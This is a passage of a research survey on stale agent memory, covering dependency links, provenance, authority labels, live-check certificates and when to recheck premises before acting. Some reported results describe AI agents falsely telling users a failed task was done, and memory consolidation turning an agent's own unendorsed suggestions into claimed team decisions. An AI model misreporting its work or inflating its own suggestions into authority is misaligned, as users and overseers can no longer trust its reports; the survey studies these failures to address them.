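Much of the same team then built Tether, which writes its own links. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that publish software, datasets and other objects to online registries. The agents must not publish anything that fails verification, but each check takes time or money. Remembering that an object has passed saves a check, provided the object would still pass.

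In one simulated history, a user pastes in records showing that the library grouse uses the model aspen, which relies on the signing key onyx. All three pass their checks. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice that onyx is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks to publish grouse. The memory contains an accurate record that grouse passed in the first session, but neither the notice nor the request connects grouse to onyx.

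This separation is common because a notice is about what failed, while a request is about what somebody wants to use. A new load reading wouldn't refer to the nightly clean-up either, and someone asking to change the clean-up wouldn't mention the load.

A better model can't solve this by reading the retrieved records more carefully. Suppose two memory stores are identical except that one contains the notice about onyx. If a request to publish grouse retrieves the same records from both, and none of them mentions the key, the agent reads identical text in both cases but should publish in only one of them. It can be right in both only by running a new check, which the memory was meant to make unnecessary.

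Tether relies on dependencies being much easier to see when the agent first reaches a verdict, because the records about aspen and onyx are usually in the same conversation then. After each session, a language model saves the verdicts, as it would save ordinary facts, and lists the exact versions each one depends on. When a later request retrieves the verdict on grouse, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled instead of passing.

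Tether never changes a pass to a fail. It also leaves the stored verdict unchanged and repeats the calculation at every retrieval, so a verdict can become usable again if its support is restored. This is close to Doyle's method, except that a language model writes the justifications.

### What Tether gained

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a benchmark of simulated histories in software, research and manufacturing. Every premise failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines. The main test had 60 histories, 720 requests and 2,903 objects, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with extended reasoning switched off. The researchers told the agent to reuse whatever its memory had already established.

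| Memory | Objects published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The fact memory used the same writing and search methods as Tether but had no links. With it, the agent published 55% of failing objects one step away from the failure and 71% of those at least three steps away. Tether reduced the number of failing objects published from 844 of 1,364 to 4, with 37% fewer checks than checking everything. Most of the avoided checks were on objects that the failures hadn't affected, where the agent made only 0.15 checks per object.

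A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most objects. In a smaller test, where the researchers told the agent to trust its memory, it published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. Tether's rate was higher than in the larger test partly because users sometimes stated dependencies in separate sessions.

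More context helped the fact memory, but even when the models that wrote and read the memory were both given the whole store, the agent still published 25% of the objects with an upstream failure.

A cruder rule treats every older verdict as unsettled after any recorded failure, even if the two aren't linked. It was as safe as Tether: with either one, the agent published 0.3% of the objects with an upstream failure. But the cruder rule led to 32% more checks, so the main benefit of the links over this rule is fewer checks. The saving would probably be larger in real use, where failures keep arriving and the cruder rule would come close to checking everything.

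Applying the links before the agent read the memory also helped, much as settling conflicts in advance had helped in *The Memory Trust Gap*. When the researchers instead showed the agent the upstream records and left it to draw the conclusion, it published 2.6% of the objects with an upstream failure.

Keeping links added little overhead, despite Gärdenfors's worry about the burden. Writing them increased the memory writer's token use by 21%, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. Unnecessary rechecks added more overhead. Of the stored passes for objects that were still sound, Tether treated 9.6% as unsettled, in every case because the store contained a mention of a newer version of something upstream. A fresh pass doesn't stop this, so the agent has to check again each time it needs the verdict.

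### When a link or a failure is missing

Tether's main results come from conversations in which the user states a dependency while asking for the verification. In these conversations, its model recorded 99.8% of the true links. Wang and colleagues also ran 20 histories in which the dependency and the request could come up in different sessions.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Objects published despite an upstream failure |
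|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The last figure is approximate because it rests on few histories, but missing links are clearly the cause. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when all the links to the failure were present, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

The two kinds of delay caused different problems. If the dependency came first, the model recorded the link every time a search retrieved the dependency, and never otherwise. If the dependency came later, the model often had the old verdict in view but didn't update it, and it missed 74 of 236 links this way. This was probably because its instructions were to update a verdict when its standing changed, and a newly stated dependency doesn't change that by itself. The first problem needs better search, while clearer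 instructions might fix much of the second.

Missing links matter more in long chains. If each link has a chance *p* of being missing, independently of the others, then for a chain of *d* links:

chance that at least one is missing = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ

If *p* is 10%, the formula gives 10% for one link and 27% for three. When Wang and colleagues deleted links at random, the number of failing objects the agent published rose roughly in line with the formula.

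Links also don't help if nobody records the failure. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, the agent published 78% of the objects with an upstream failure when it used the fact memory and 30% when it used links. About half of the errors with links involved a missing link. In the rest, the model hadn't recorded the failure, typically because the user had mentioned it while asking for something else.

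The same thing happened with GPT-6 Luna on real security advisories for the Go programming language. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published none of the affected dependents with Tether and 62% with the fact memory. When the user only mentioned the advisory, the model usually did not mark the affected versions as failing. The agent still published no dependents with Tether, but only because the store already listed the fixed version and Tether treats any newer version as a reason to recheck. Without that rule, the agent published 54% of them.

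Even with links, an agent needs a reliable way to record failures. Wang and colleagues advise an agent to check everything if its links may be incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

### Are reasons as easy to record as software dependencies?

A system probably can't work out which decisions no longer hold when a premise fails. Software dependencies are unusually easy to record because developers list them in files with exact names and version numbers. FALLOUT also states every dependency outright, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer one.

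Records of design decisions often omit the premises. If a system missed links at the 28% rate that Sandulu and colleagues found for unwritten premises in architecture decision records (ADRs), a chain of two links would have a 48% chance of missing at least one. A model can suggest the missing links, but some of its suggestions will be wrong. A wrong link usually means only an extra check for Tether, but it could lead a team to hold a meeting to reconsider a good decision.

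Premises can also fail by degrees. A signing key is either valid or not, but a rise from 50 to 80 jobs a second may weaken the case for PostgreSQL without defeating it. The fuller version of the queue's ADR handles this by including a threshold for the load, but some considerations are hard to express as thresholds. "One system is simpler to run than two" might matter a great deal to a team of three and very little to a team of fifty, with no obvious team size at which it stops being a good reason.

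Reasons can also combine in more complicated ways. Tether treats a verdict as failed if anything it depends on fails, which is correct for verification but not for the email cap, because the cap has two independent reasons. Doyle's 1979 system could represent such alternatives, and an agent could record them in the same way. A choice based on five modest advantages, where losing any one makes little difference but losing three changes the answer, would be harder to record.

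Finally, withdrawing support for a decision doesn't undo it. When L fails in the worked example, the PostgreSQL decision and the nightly clean-up both lose their justification. But the queue is still in PostgreSQL, and its table will keep growing until somebody moves the queue. An agent that deleted the clean-up job before then would make the overload worse. The clean-up should therefore depend on the queue being in PostgreSQL, which stays true until the move, rather than on the decision to keep it there. The email cap needs the same correction, because limiting the load on PostgreSQL matters even more once that load has risen.

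## Does a link to the source get an old decision rechecked?

A link to the source often doesn't get an old decision rechecked if the agent can make only a few checks and the decision looks settled. Tether follows its stored links automatically, but most agents have to choose which links to open. In experiments by Nakayashiki, agents could have opened one linked record to learn that a restriction no longer applied, but they usually opened other records. The step that turns conversations into memories also often loses or distorts the link.

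### What provenance can and cannot show

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recommends storing each memory with its source, its date, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it and an account of how the agent transformed that evidence. The PostgreSQL note might link to January's load measurement and to the session in which the agent chose PostgreSQL.

Such links show where a memory came from, but not whether it still applies. A booking confirmation, for example, is still genuine and traceable after somebody cancels the booking. *TRACE* therefore separately stores two further relations, one for any later event that changed whether the memory applies and one for what the memory is evidence for. A link also doesn't prove that the source was right.

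Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A log might show that an agent read the PostgreSQL note just before adding a feature to the queue. This is evidence that the note influenced the change, but the note may no longer have justified it.

The seven agent memory systems in the survey's comparison all had at least some support for tracing how memories are written and retrieved. None had full support for detecting stale memories or for verifying memories against evidence. (The seven don't include Zep, which records when facts stop being true.)

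### Which sources agents choose to open

Nakayashiki's agent plans growth experiments for an invented software company. It inherits six one-line memories, each linked to a record in an archive. According to one, a discount brought in 31% more new accounts but cut renewals by 12 points, so the company should not repeat it. A later analysis found that the reported fall in renewals was an error and approved discounts as a response to price competition, but nobody updated the memory.

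The agent can open two of the six records. Three days later, a competitor cuts its prices a second time and the agent has to choose a response. If it opened the discount record, it has seen both the original result and the correction.

The main experiment had 1,800 runs with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents always used both checks, but they opened the discount record in 20.1% of runs, below the 33.3% expected from choosing at random. When the memory left out the fall in renewals and the restriction, they opened the discount record in 66.9% of runs.

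In 150 of the runs, the agent chose its own checks and its memory contained a restriction that the company had since withdrawn. The agent followed the old restriction in 77.3% of these runs. Nearly all of these failures came from not opening the record, since every agent that chose to open it then used the discount.

To measure how much the choice of record mattered, Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to the discount record. Decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, an increase of 74.0 percentage points. The five remaining agents acknowledged the correction but chose something else. The reasons agents gave for such choices included distrust of a single, conveniently timed re-analysis, which is a fair objection. Redirecting the check made almost no difference when the restriction was still valid, so it didn't simply push agents towards discounts.

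One run that Nakayashiki published in full suggests that agents skip the record behind an option because they have already used the memory to rule that option out. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected discounts because the memory linked them to lost renewals. It asked only for the records behind its plan to improve the messages that new users see and behind a related plan.

A follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), provides stronger evidence that an agent's plan directs its checks. Nakayashiki gave agents descriptions of two plans and changed a single letter that marked which one was active. In this study, the memory described the discount favourably and didn't mention the restriction. When agents could check only one record, they asked for the discount record in 88.0% of runs with the discount plan active and 10.0%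 with the other plan active.

This is a problem for notes that rule something out. Suppose an agent inherits the note "Don't use Redis, because operations doesn't run it" and has to make the job queue faster. It will probably plan changes to PostgreSQL and check its notes about PostgreSQL. It probably won't check the note about Redis, which may need checking most, because it has already left Redis out of the plan on the basis of that note.

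### The cost and benefit of stating a restriction

The main experiment also shows how the written restriction affected the final decision. The table gives the share of runs in which agents avoided the discount, with 150 runs in each cell. The last column is the measure of responsiveness proposed earlier for the PostgreSQL experiment.

| | Restriction still valid | Restriction withdrawn | Responsiveness (points) |
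|---|---|---|---|
| Memory states the restriction | 99.3% | 77.3% | 22.0 |
| Memory leaves it out | 78.7% | 14.0% | 64.7 |

Stating the restriction in memory almost eliminated violations while the restriction was valid, but it also led most agents to keep following the restriction after it was withdrawn. Agents whose memory omitted the restriction responded much better to the change, largely because they opened the source more often and found the current position there.

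This still doesn't isolate the effect of writing down a reason. The two versions differ in both the restriction and the reason for it, so either could have discouraged checking.

These figures also aren't a reason for agents to leave restrictions out of their notes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the figures favour stating the restriction unless more than about a quarter of such restrictions have been withdrawn. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it is probably lower in a well-kept project.

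### How far the result extends

The redirected check produced similar gains in several repeats. With new wording, it raised the share of decisions that followed the current record by 72.7 points. In a second scenario, about choosing a supplier, the gain was initially 61.3 points. Nakayashiki then found that a deadline in the text gave agents a good reason not to switch suppliers, and the gain rose to 73.3 points after a correction. In a further test of ten models, mostly from other organisations, every model showed a gain, and the average was 62.0 points.

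Models differed in what they checked without help. Grok 4.6 failed to open the discount record in 12% of runs, and gpt-oss-120b in all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 never opened it in the main experiment but always opened the equivalent record in the corrected supplier scenario, so a model's behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

The number of checks also matters. In a separate experiment with the six original models, Nakayashiki varied how many of the six records an agent could open.

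| Records the agent could open | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it chose the discount record | 5.3% | 17.0% | 41.7% | 88.7% |
| Expected from random choice | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

With four checks, agents chose the discount record more often than chance, so they seem to treat a stated restriction as a low priority rather than as beyond question. Redirecting one of the four checks gained only 10.7 points. But an agent with hundreds of notes can seldom open two-thirds of its sources, so the left-hand columns are probably closer to ordinary work.

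Nakayashiki wrote all the scenarios and carried out all the replications, and every store had only six memories. The archive also made corrections unusually easy to find, whereas in a real project the link might lead only to January's load measurement, and the agent would have to search for a newer one. The experiments are good evidence that agents can leave an important link unopened, but they don't measure how often this causes harm in practice.

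### Telling the agent what to check

Redirecting a check isn't a practical remedy, because Nakayashiki already knew which memory was stale, and a memory system usually lacks that information. Nakayashiki therefore also tested two cues that don't require it.

The first cue was the date of the latest record, which Nakayashiki displayed beside every memory. Three of the six memories had a newer record on file. Agents chose the discount record in 15.3% of runs with the dates and 19.3% without them. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 11.3 points to a rise of 3.3, so the test can't rule out a small effect in either direction. Agents did turn more often to another memory with a newer record, but that record confirmed what they already had. They could tell from a date that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered. The instructions may also have weakened the cue by telling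 agents that the archive would return the "original" record.

The second cue was a one-sentence rule telling agents to prioritize memories that state a limit or ban on one of the available actions. Three memories stated limits, and one of them was out of date. Agents allowed two checks chose to check the stale memory's source in 99.7% of runs, up from 10.0%. When the restriction had been withdrawn, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150, a gain of 89.3 percentage points. The rule caused no detectable harm when the restriction was still valid.

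The result was weaker with a single check, where agents chose the stale memory in 43.7% of runs, not far above the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three limits at random. The rule gets agents to check limits but doesn't identify the stale one. With thirty limits and two checks, picking at random would reach a particular stale limit only about 7% of the time. The stale limit in the test was also an obvious one to check because it blocked the most tempting action. A rule like this would do less to uncover a stale limit that seemed unrelated to the task.

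### Pointing to a record or explaining what to look for

If a memory system flags a note as possibly stale, it could add an instruction to check that note. Nakayashiki's follow-up tested two versions of this instruction, with one check available. The first gave only the record's identifier, "memory_73". The second described what to look for, a "record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take".

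| Runs in which the model chose the intended record | Identifier only | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Each of three GPT-5.6 models | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Across the six models, the description worked in 91.2% of runs and the identifier in 56.2%. On nine other models, the figures were 83.3% and 76.1%, and the difference was too uncertain to pass the test Nakayashiki had set in advance. A description's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model.

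Combining the description and the identifier could make things worse. When Nakayashiki added the identifier in brackets after the description, Opus 5 went from choosing the intended record in all 40 runs to choosing it in none. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, almost stopped choosing it too. Adding the line "(set by the operator; follow it)" reversed most or all of the drop for all three models. So did allowing a second check, although the models still used the first one elsewhere.

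These models may treat an unexplained identifier in inherited notes as an instruction from an unknown source. The effect of the operator line fits this explanation, but that line also makes the instruction more prominent and forceful, and Nakayashiki doesn't claim to have found the cause. Small changes in wording also mattered. When the description referred to a direction "not currently in your plan", Opus 5 followed it in only 7 of 40 runs.

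Getting an agent to check the right record also doesn't guarantee a better decision. The description raised Opus 5's rate of following a superseding record by 100 points but lowered Fable 5.1's by 32. In that test, Fable 5.1 opened the intended record less often with the description than without it. Anyone relying on such an instruction would need to test its exact wording on the model they use, and retest after changing either. A memory system that opened the source itself and showed the agent the current record would be more dependable.

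### Suggestions that turn into decisions

All of these experiments assume that each memory has a correct link to its source, but that link is often missing. Ding and colleagues call provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because a summary of many sourced episodes tends to have no source of its own. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns that a tentative finding can also lose its caveats during consolidation.

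In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the authority behind a statement when memory is consolidated. For example, if an agent suggests keeping the queue in PostgreSQL and nobody replies, consolidation might turn this into "The team decided to keep the queue in PostgreSQL". Silva and Gama found the same kind of error in AI-written ADRs.

The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same content came only from a tool, a document or the agent itself, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

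When the user hadn't endorsed the content, the models left it out 74.0% of the time, kept it with its source or uncertainty 8.2% of the time, and gave it more authority than it deserved 17.8% of the time. They therefore inflated the authority of about two-thirds of the unendorsed content they kept. Inflation occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and the other combination avoided it only by keeping no unendorsed content.

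Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a memory and a task that depended on it. Without any information about the source, agents couldn't tell whether the user had endorsed the memory. They acted on it in 50.3% of the cases where the user never had and 49.4% of those where the user had.

| What the agent had besides the content | Acted without the user's endorsement | Acted correctly with it |
|---|---|---|
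| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source described in the memory's text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Separate label for what the memory may authorise | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Describing the source helped only a little, perhaps because the agent still had to work out what it was allowed to do based on that source. In a complete system where a model assigned the labels automatically, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the agent still completed about 40% of legitimate tasks.

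These labels record who had the authority to make a statement, not whether it is still true. A user's remark from January that operations doesn't run Redis would still be labelled authorised in September. The test also treated all tool output as unendorsed, so a fresh dashboard reading would have less authority than the user's outdated remark. Zhan and colleagues note that a real system could make exceptions for trusted tools. Live checks of a premise would need such exceptions.

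### Links that cover only part of the evidence

The passages a memory links to may not fully support it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that models had written from two collections of long conversations. The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories from one collection and 51.0% from the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these, but 17–21% of all the memories remained unsupported.

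This limits what an agent can learn from opening a link. The PostgreSQL note might link to the session where somebody measured the load, while the fact that operations didn't run Redis came from another session. An agent that opened the link could check the first premise but might conclude that nobody had established the second. Each premise of a decision needs its own link.

Other memories go beyond their evidence. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The stored memory described her as "actively building" the academy with her friends' support. A similar error could turn "operations may install Redis" into "operations runs Redis".

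Checking memories before saving them didn't reliably prevent this. Three models accepted 59% to about 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. Asking for more thorough checks sometimes made a model reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao added four true details for the model to confirm, Gemma accepted 2.6% of valid memories, down from 93.3%.

Repeated rewriting appeared to add errors. With Gemma, the share of memories that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 15.8% when first written to 78.1% by the fourth round. The mix of memories and the number of citations also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Still, the increase is a good reason to build each new summary from the original records instead of the previous summary.

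### Counting how often an agent learned something

Some systems keep a count of how many experiences led to a memory. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at IBM. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons. It then merges lessons that give the same advice into guidelines, and each guideline records how many lessons went into it. In one test, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines.

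The team found two faults in the counts. One version of the merging step copied only a fixed list of fields into each new guideline and silently dropped the count. Another counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice. The software now checks that the counts across all guidelines add up to the original number of lessons, and it keeps any lesson the model left out of a merge.

An accurate count of the lessons behind a guideline can still be misleading. Under one guideline with a high count, the agent had to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items a page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the guideline. Jayaram and colleagues fixed the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page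 came back empty.

The check on the totals also doesn't show whether the lessons were independent or all came from one note. Jayaram and colleagues' system cannot mark a guideline as contradicted or stale, and the researchers would not let such a system run unattended without a signal of correctness or recency.

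## When should an agent check the premises again before acting?

An agent should recheck a decision's premises just before acting if a mistake would be serious, the check is easy, and the result could change what the agent does. It can often rely on its notes for a small action that is easy to undo. Agents tend to stop checking things that have worked before, so it is safer for the surrounding software to run the check.

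Dependency links and source links don't help when nobody has recorded the change. The agent can detect it only by querying the live system, such as the queue's load dashboard.

### Saving a test with each conclusion

Ren and Zhang's Derivation-Certificate Memory, published in November 2026, saves a few live checks along with each conclusion. It works in five steps:

1. The agent solves a task the long way, for example by looking up a phone number to find a friend's Venmo account.
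2. The memory system saves the answer with a certificate, which lists some read-only queries and the value each one returned.
3. When a later task calls for the same answer, the system confirms that the answer follows from the saved values.
4. The system runs the queries again.
5. If every value matches, the agent reuses the answer. If any value differs, the agent solves the task again.

The queries don't involve a language model, so they take little compute. For a payment, a match confirms only who should receive the money, and the agent still has to send it.

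A certificate for the PostgreSQL decision might look like this:

| Query | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Has the queue's load stayed below 300 jobs a second for the past week? | Yes |
| Is Redis on the operations team's list of supported services? | No |

The values must match exactly, so if a query returned the load itself, the check would fail as soon as the load went from 48 jobs a second to 49. A yes-or-no query that checks whether the load is below a threshold avoids this. Every value must match, so a team that considers low load a sufficient reason should leave out the Redis query.

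*PreAct* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It saves a completed task as a program and, when repeating the task, checks the live screen before each action.

### What happened when the facts changed silently

Ren and Zhang tested their method on StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Venmo, Spotify and Gmail. An agent attempts each task in six separate sessions. In one set of runs, the researchers change the apps' data after the third session, without telling the agent, so that the task has a different correct answer or target. In the other set, the correct answer and target stay the same.

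The main results cover 700 tasks, and the researchers had designed certificates for nearly all of them. The table shows the last three sessions. The resource-use figure combines model calls, app calls and the amount of text processed.

| | Success, no change | Success after a silent change | Cost per success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 |
| Ordinary retrieval memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 |
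| Certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 |

Ordinary memory was the best option while nothing changed and by far the worst afterwards. It also led the agent to act on the wrong target, for example by paying a stranger, in 143 of 849 sessions, compared with once without memory and once with certificates. Counting only completed tasks would have hidden this problem, because after the change the agent completed more of these action tasks with ordinary memory (43.3%) than with certificates (40.6%) or no memory (37.1%).

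When Ren and Zhang removed the live queries and kept the rest of the system, success in the first session after the change fell from 65.7% to 8.0%.

The main advantage of certificates over having no memory is lower cost. They cut the cost of each success by about a quarter after a change and by more than half when nothing had changed. The success rate after a change differs by only 1.7 points, about as much as it varied between repeated runs on 100 of the tasks.

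The researchers had already confirmed that their certificates would catch the planned changes, so it is unsurprising that the certificates rejected all 537 outdated answers in the first session after the change. In a more realistic test, a model had to write its own queries for 87 unfamiliar tasks, and it produced usable certificates for 54. In the first session after the change, these caught 34 of 37 outdated answers and missed the others because the model had left out a premise. The success rate was about the same as with no memory (55.9% against 55.2%), and the cost was 23% lower.

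### False alarms and fixed time limits

A check that reacts to every change would be nearly useless, because something in a busy system is always changing. To test for false alarms, Ren and Zhang altered data that didn't affect the answers, for example by adding unrelated payments. The hand-designed certificates raised no false alarms in 3,271 checks. In a separate simulation, a cruder check looked at far more data than the answer depended on, and it raised false alarms in 41.3% of cases for one type of question.

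One test compared live checks with fixed time limits, which make the agent solve a task again once its saved answer reaches a certain age. The test followed 49 tasks over ten sessions, with changes at irregular times.

| | Success after relevant changes | Model calls per session when only irrelevant data changed | Cost per success, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12.0% | 3.0 | 88 |
| Limit of two sessions | 69.6% | 7.1 | 113 |
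| Limit of three sessions | 70.1% | 5.6 | 99 |
| Limit of four sessions | 65.8% | 4.9 | 91 |
| Certificates with repair | 89.1% | 0.9 | 59 |

Short limits made the agent redo work that was still valid, and even the shortest one let some outdated answers through. The version of certificates in this test also showed the agent which facts had changed and could repeat saved steps without using the model. In another test, these two extra features barely affected success after a change (72.3% against 71.7%) but reduced costs, so they probably explain more of the cost advantage than of the difference in success.

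### Trust, check or decide again

A review date has to be set before anyone knows what the agent will be doing, but just before an action, the agent can weigh the harm that action might do. It can then trust the note, check the premises, or work out the decision from scratch.

Let *p* be the chance that the premises have failed, *c* the cost of a check, *s* the cost of deciding again, and *L* the loss from acting on an outdated decision. If checks and new decisions are always right, the expected costs are:

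trust = *p* × *L*

check = *c* + *p* × *s*

decide again = *s*

For the queue, suppose that the premises have a 10% chance of no longer being true, that reading the dashboard takes 2 minutes, and that deciding again takes an hour. The table gives each expected loss in minutes. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Loss if outdated | Trust | Check, always right | Check, right 90% of the time | Decide again |
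|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one small type of job to the queue | 30 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 60 |
| Build a new feature on the queue | 500 | 50 | 8 | 18 | 60 |
| Sign a three-year contract for a bigger PostgreSQL server | 30,000 | 3,000 | 8 | 313 | 60 |

The agent should trust the note for the small job and check the dashboard before building the feature. The right choice for the contract depends on how reliable the check is. A check that is wrong one time in ten would miss failed premises in 1% of all cases. With 30,000 minutes at stake, that is an expected loss of 300 minutes, so the agent would do better to skip the check and spend an hour on a new decision. With this less reliable check, trusting the note takes the least expected time for losses below about 140 minutes, checking takes the least for losses up to about 4,700 minutes, and deciding again takes the least beyond that.

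Irreversible actions change the answer because they raise *L*. If the team can move a new feature to Redis later, the loss is limited to the work of moving it and any trouble before then. But nobody can easily cancel the contract or recover a payment from a stranger, so the full loss counts. Even a small chance that the new decision is wrong then matters, and the agent may do best to leave the action to a person.

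*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves a similar result for an agent whose safe alternative is to decline the action. As the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from going ahead to checking first, and then to declining without checking, because an unreliable check can't provide enough reassurance. The paper also uses an older principle from decision theory, that information is worth the effort of getting only if it could change what the agent does. In the first row of the table, deciding again would take longer than putting up with an outdated decision. The agent should add the small job whatever the dashboard shows, so it has no reason to check the dashboard.

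A slow check can also be pointless. If confirming the server's limit required a 55-minute load test, checking would take 61 minutes on average, slightly longer than deciding again. Similarly, Ren and Zhang found in their simulation that when a question depended on many facts, checking every fact took as much work as solving the problem again.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* tests a program, AMV-Guard, that makes this kind of calculation before each action. When the researchers varied only the possible loss, not the memory or the action, AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. On one benchmark, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed rule with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

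The results were weaker on a second benchmark, which used the same simulated apps as StaleWorld. AMV-Guard approved a harmful action in about 8% of cases, compared with 19% for an agent that always went ahead. But the agent with AMV-Guard also completed fewer tasks (28.0% against 35.5%).

### Agents stop checking what has worked before

The calculation doesn't help if the agent never considers checking. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants under "attendees", as the calendar requires. The calendar then renames this field "guests". It still accepts requests that use the old name, but saves those meetings without participants.

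The tool's description listed the new name, but agents that had used the old name often used it again. Some changes were harder to see, such as reversing a priority scale of 1 to 4 that the documentation didn't explain. In those cases, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with up-to-date experience and 23% for agents with outdated experience. When agents failed, they nearly always told the user that the task was done.

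Experienced agents rarely looked anything up. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before making a change, whether or not their experience was still valid. Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience:

| Added to the task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction to read the documentation, next to the request | 99% | 25% |
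| Instruction to read back the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Telling the agent that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling it to read the documentation worked very well if the documentation contained the answer, but hardly helped otherwise. Having the agent read back the result was the most dependable remedy because it showed what the service had done, though it more than doubled the number of model calls.

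However, an agent reads back after acting, when it can still correct a calendar entry but can't take back a payment. Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, and these results suggest that the software around the agent should run it automatically, as Derivation-Certificate Memory does.

### What products do

Few researchers have studied how to check a record before a system treats it as current. Ding and colleagues counted only 87 works that dealt with this among the 435 in their survey, and most of those did so indirectly.

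Some products do check the premises again before acting. GitHub (2026) explains that Copilot Memory stores each fact about a project with a reason and citations to the lines of code that support it. Copilot is instructed to open those lines before using the fact, then save a corrected version if the code contradicts it or save it again with a new date if it holds up. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in January, every memory expired after 28 days, not only unused ones.

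GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) claims that because of these checks, "stale or inaccurate context is never used". That is too strong, because the citations may not cover the reason for a fact. In GitHub's example, a memory records that a version number must match in three files because a mismatch could break the connection between two parts of the software. Opening the files shows whether the numbers match, but not whether a mismatch would still break anything. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot relies on its "best judgment" for users' personal preferences, which code can't confirm.

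GitHub tested the checks by planting memories that contradicted the code. It reports that agents consistently caught them but gives no figures, and contradictions that show up in the code are the easiest kind to catch. In a trial with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. This is good evidence that the feature as a whole is useful, but the trial didn't compare memory with and without the checks.

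Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, published in October 2026, proposes a design that relies less on the model's judgement. In its example, a manager tells an agent that the Atlas project is due on 15 December. The date in the official schedule later changes to 18 November, and an agent that answers from memory gives the old date. In Microsoft's design, the agent remembers the manager's preferred report format but looks up the due date in the official schedule. The application's rules determine when a fact must be looked up again. If the look-up fails, the agent may show the saved value, with its source and date, only if those rules allow it.

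This is a sensible way to handle a failed look-up when the agent is only answering a question, but an old date with a label wouldn't justify an irreversible action. The design works best for facts with one official source, and Microsoft gives no test results for it.

Codex also has memories, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises users to keep rules that must always apply in instruction files or project documents. According to a February 2026 change note in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex's code, the agent's instructions cover how to weigh the risk that a fact has changed against the effort of checking it.

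### What a live check can miss

A certificate detects only the changes its queries check for. Ren and Zhang's certificate for a user's most-played song saves time by checking only which songs are in the collection and the play counts of the top three. When the researchers moved a lower-ranked song straight to the top, certificates of this kind missed the change in all 18 tests. Checking every item caught all 18 changes but needed about three times as many queries.

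The queue's certificate has a similar gap. If each job started to take ten times as long, PostgreSQL might struggle at 100 jobs a second while both queries still returned their saved values. The certificate also checks only the old reasons, so it would miss a new queue service that was cheaper and simpler than either PostgreSQL or Redis.

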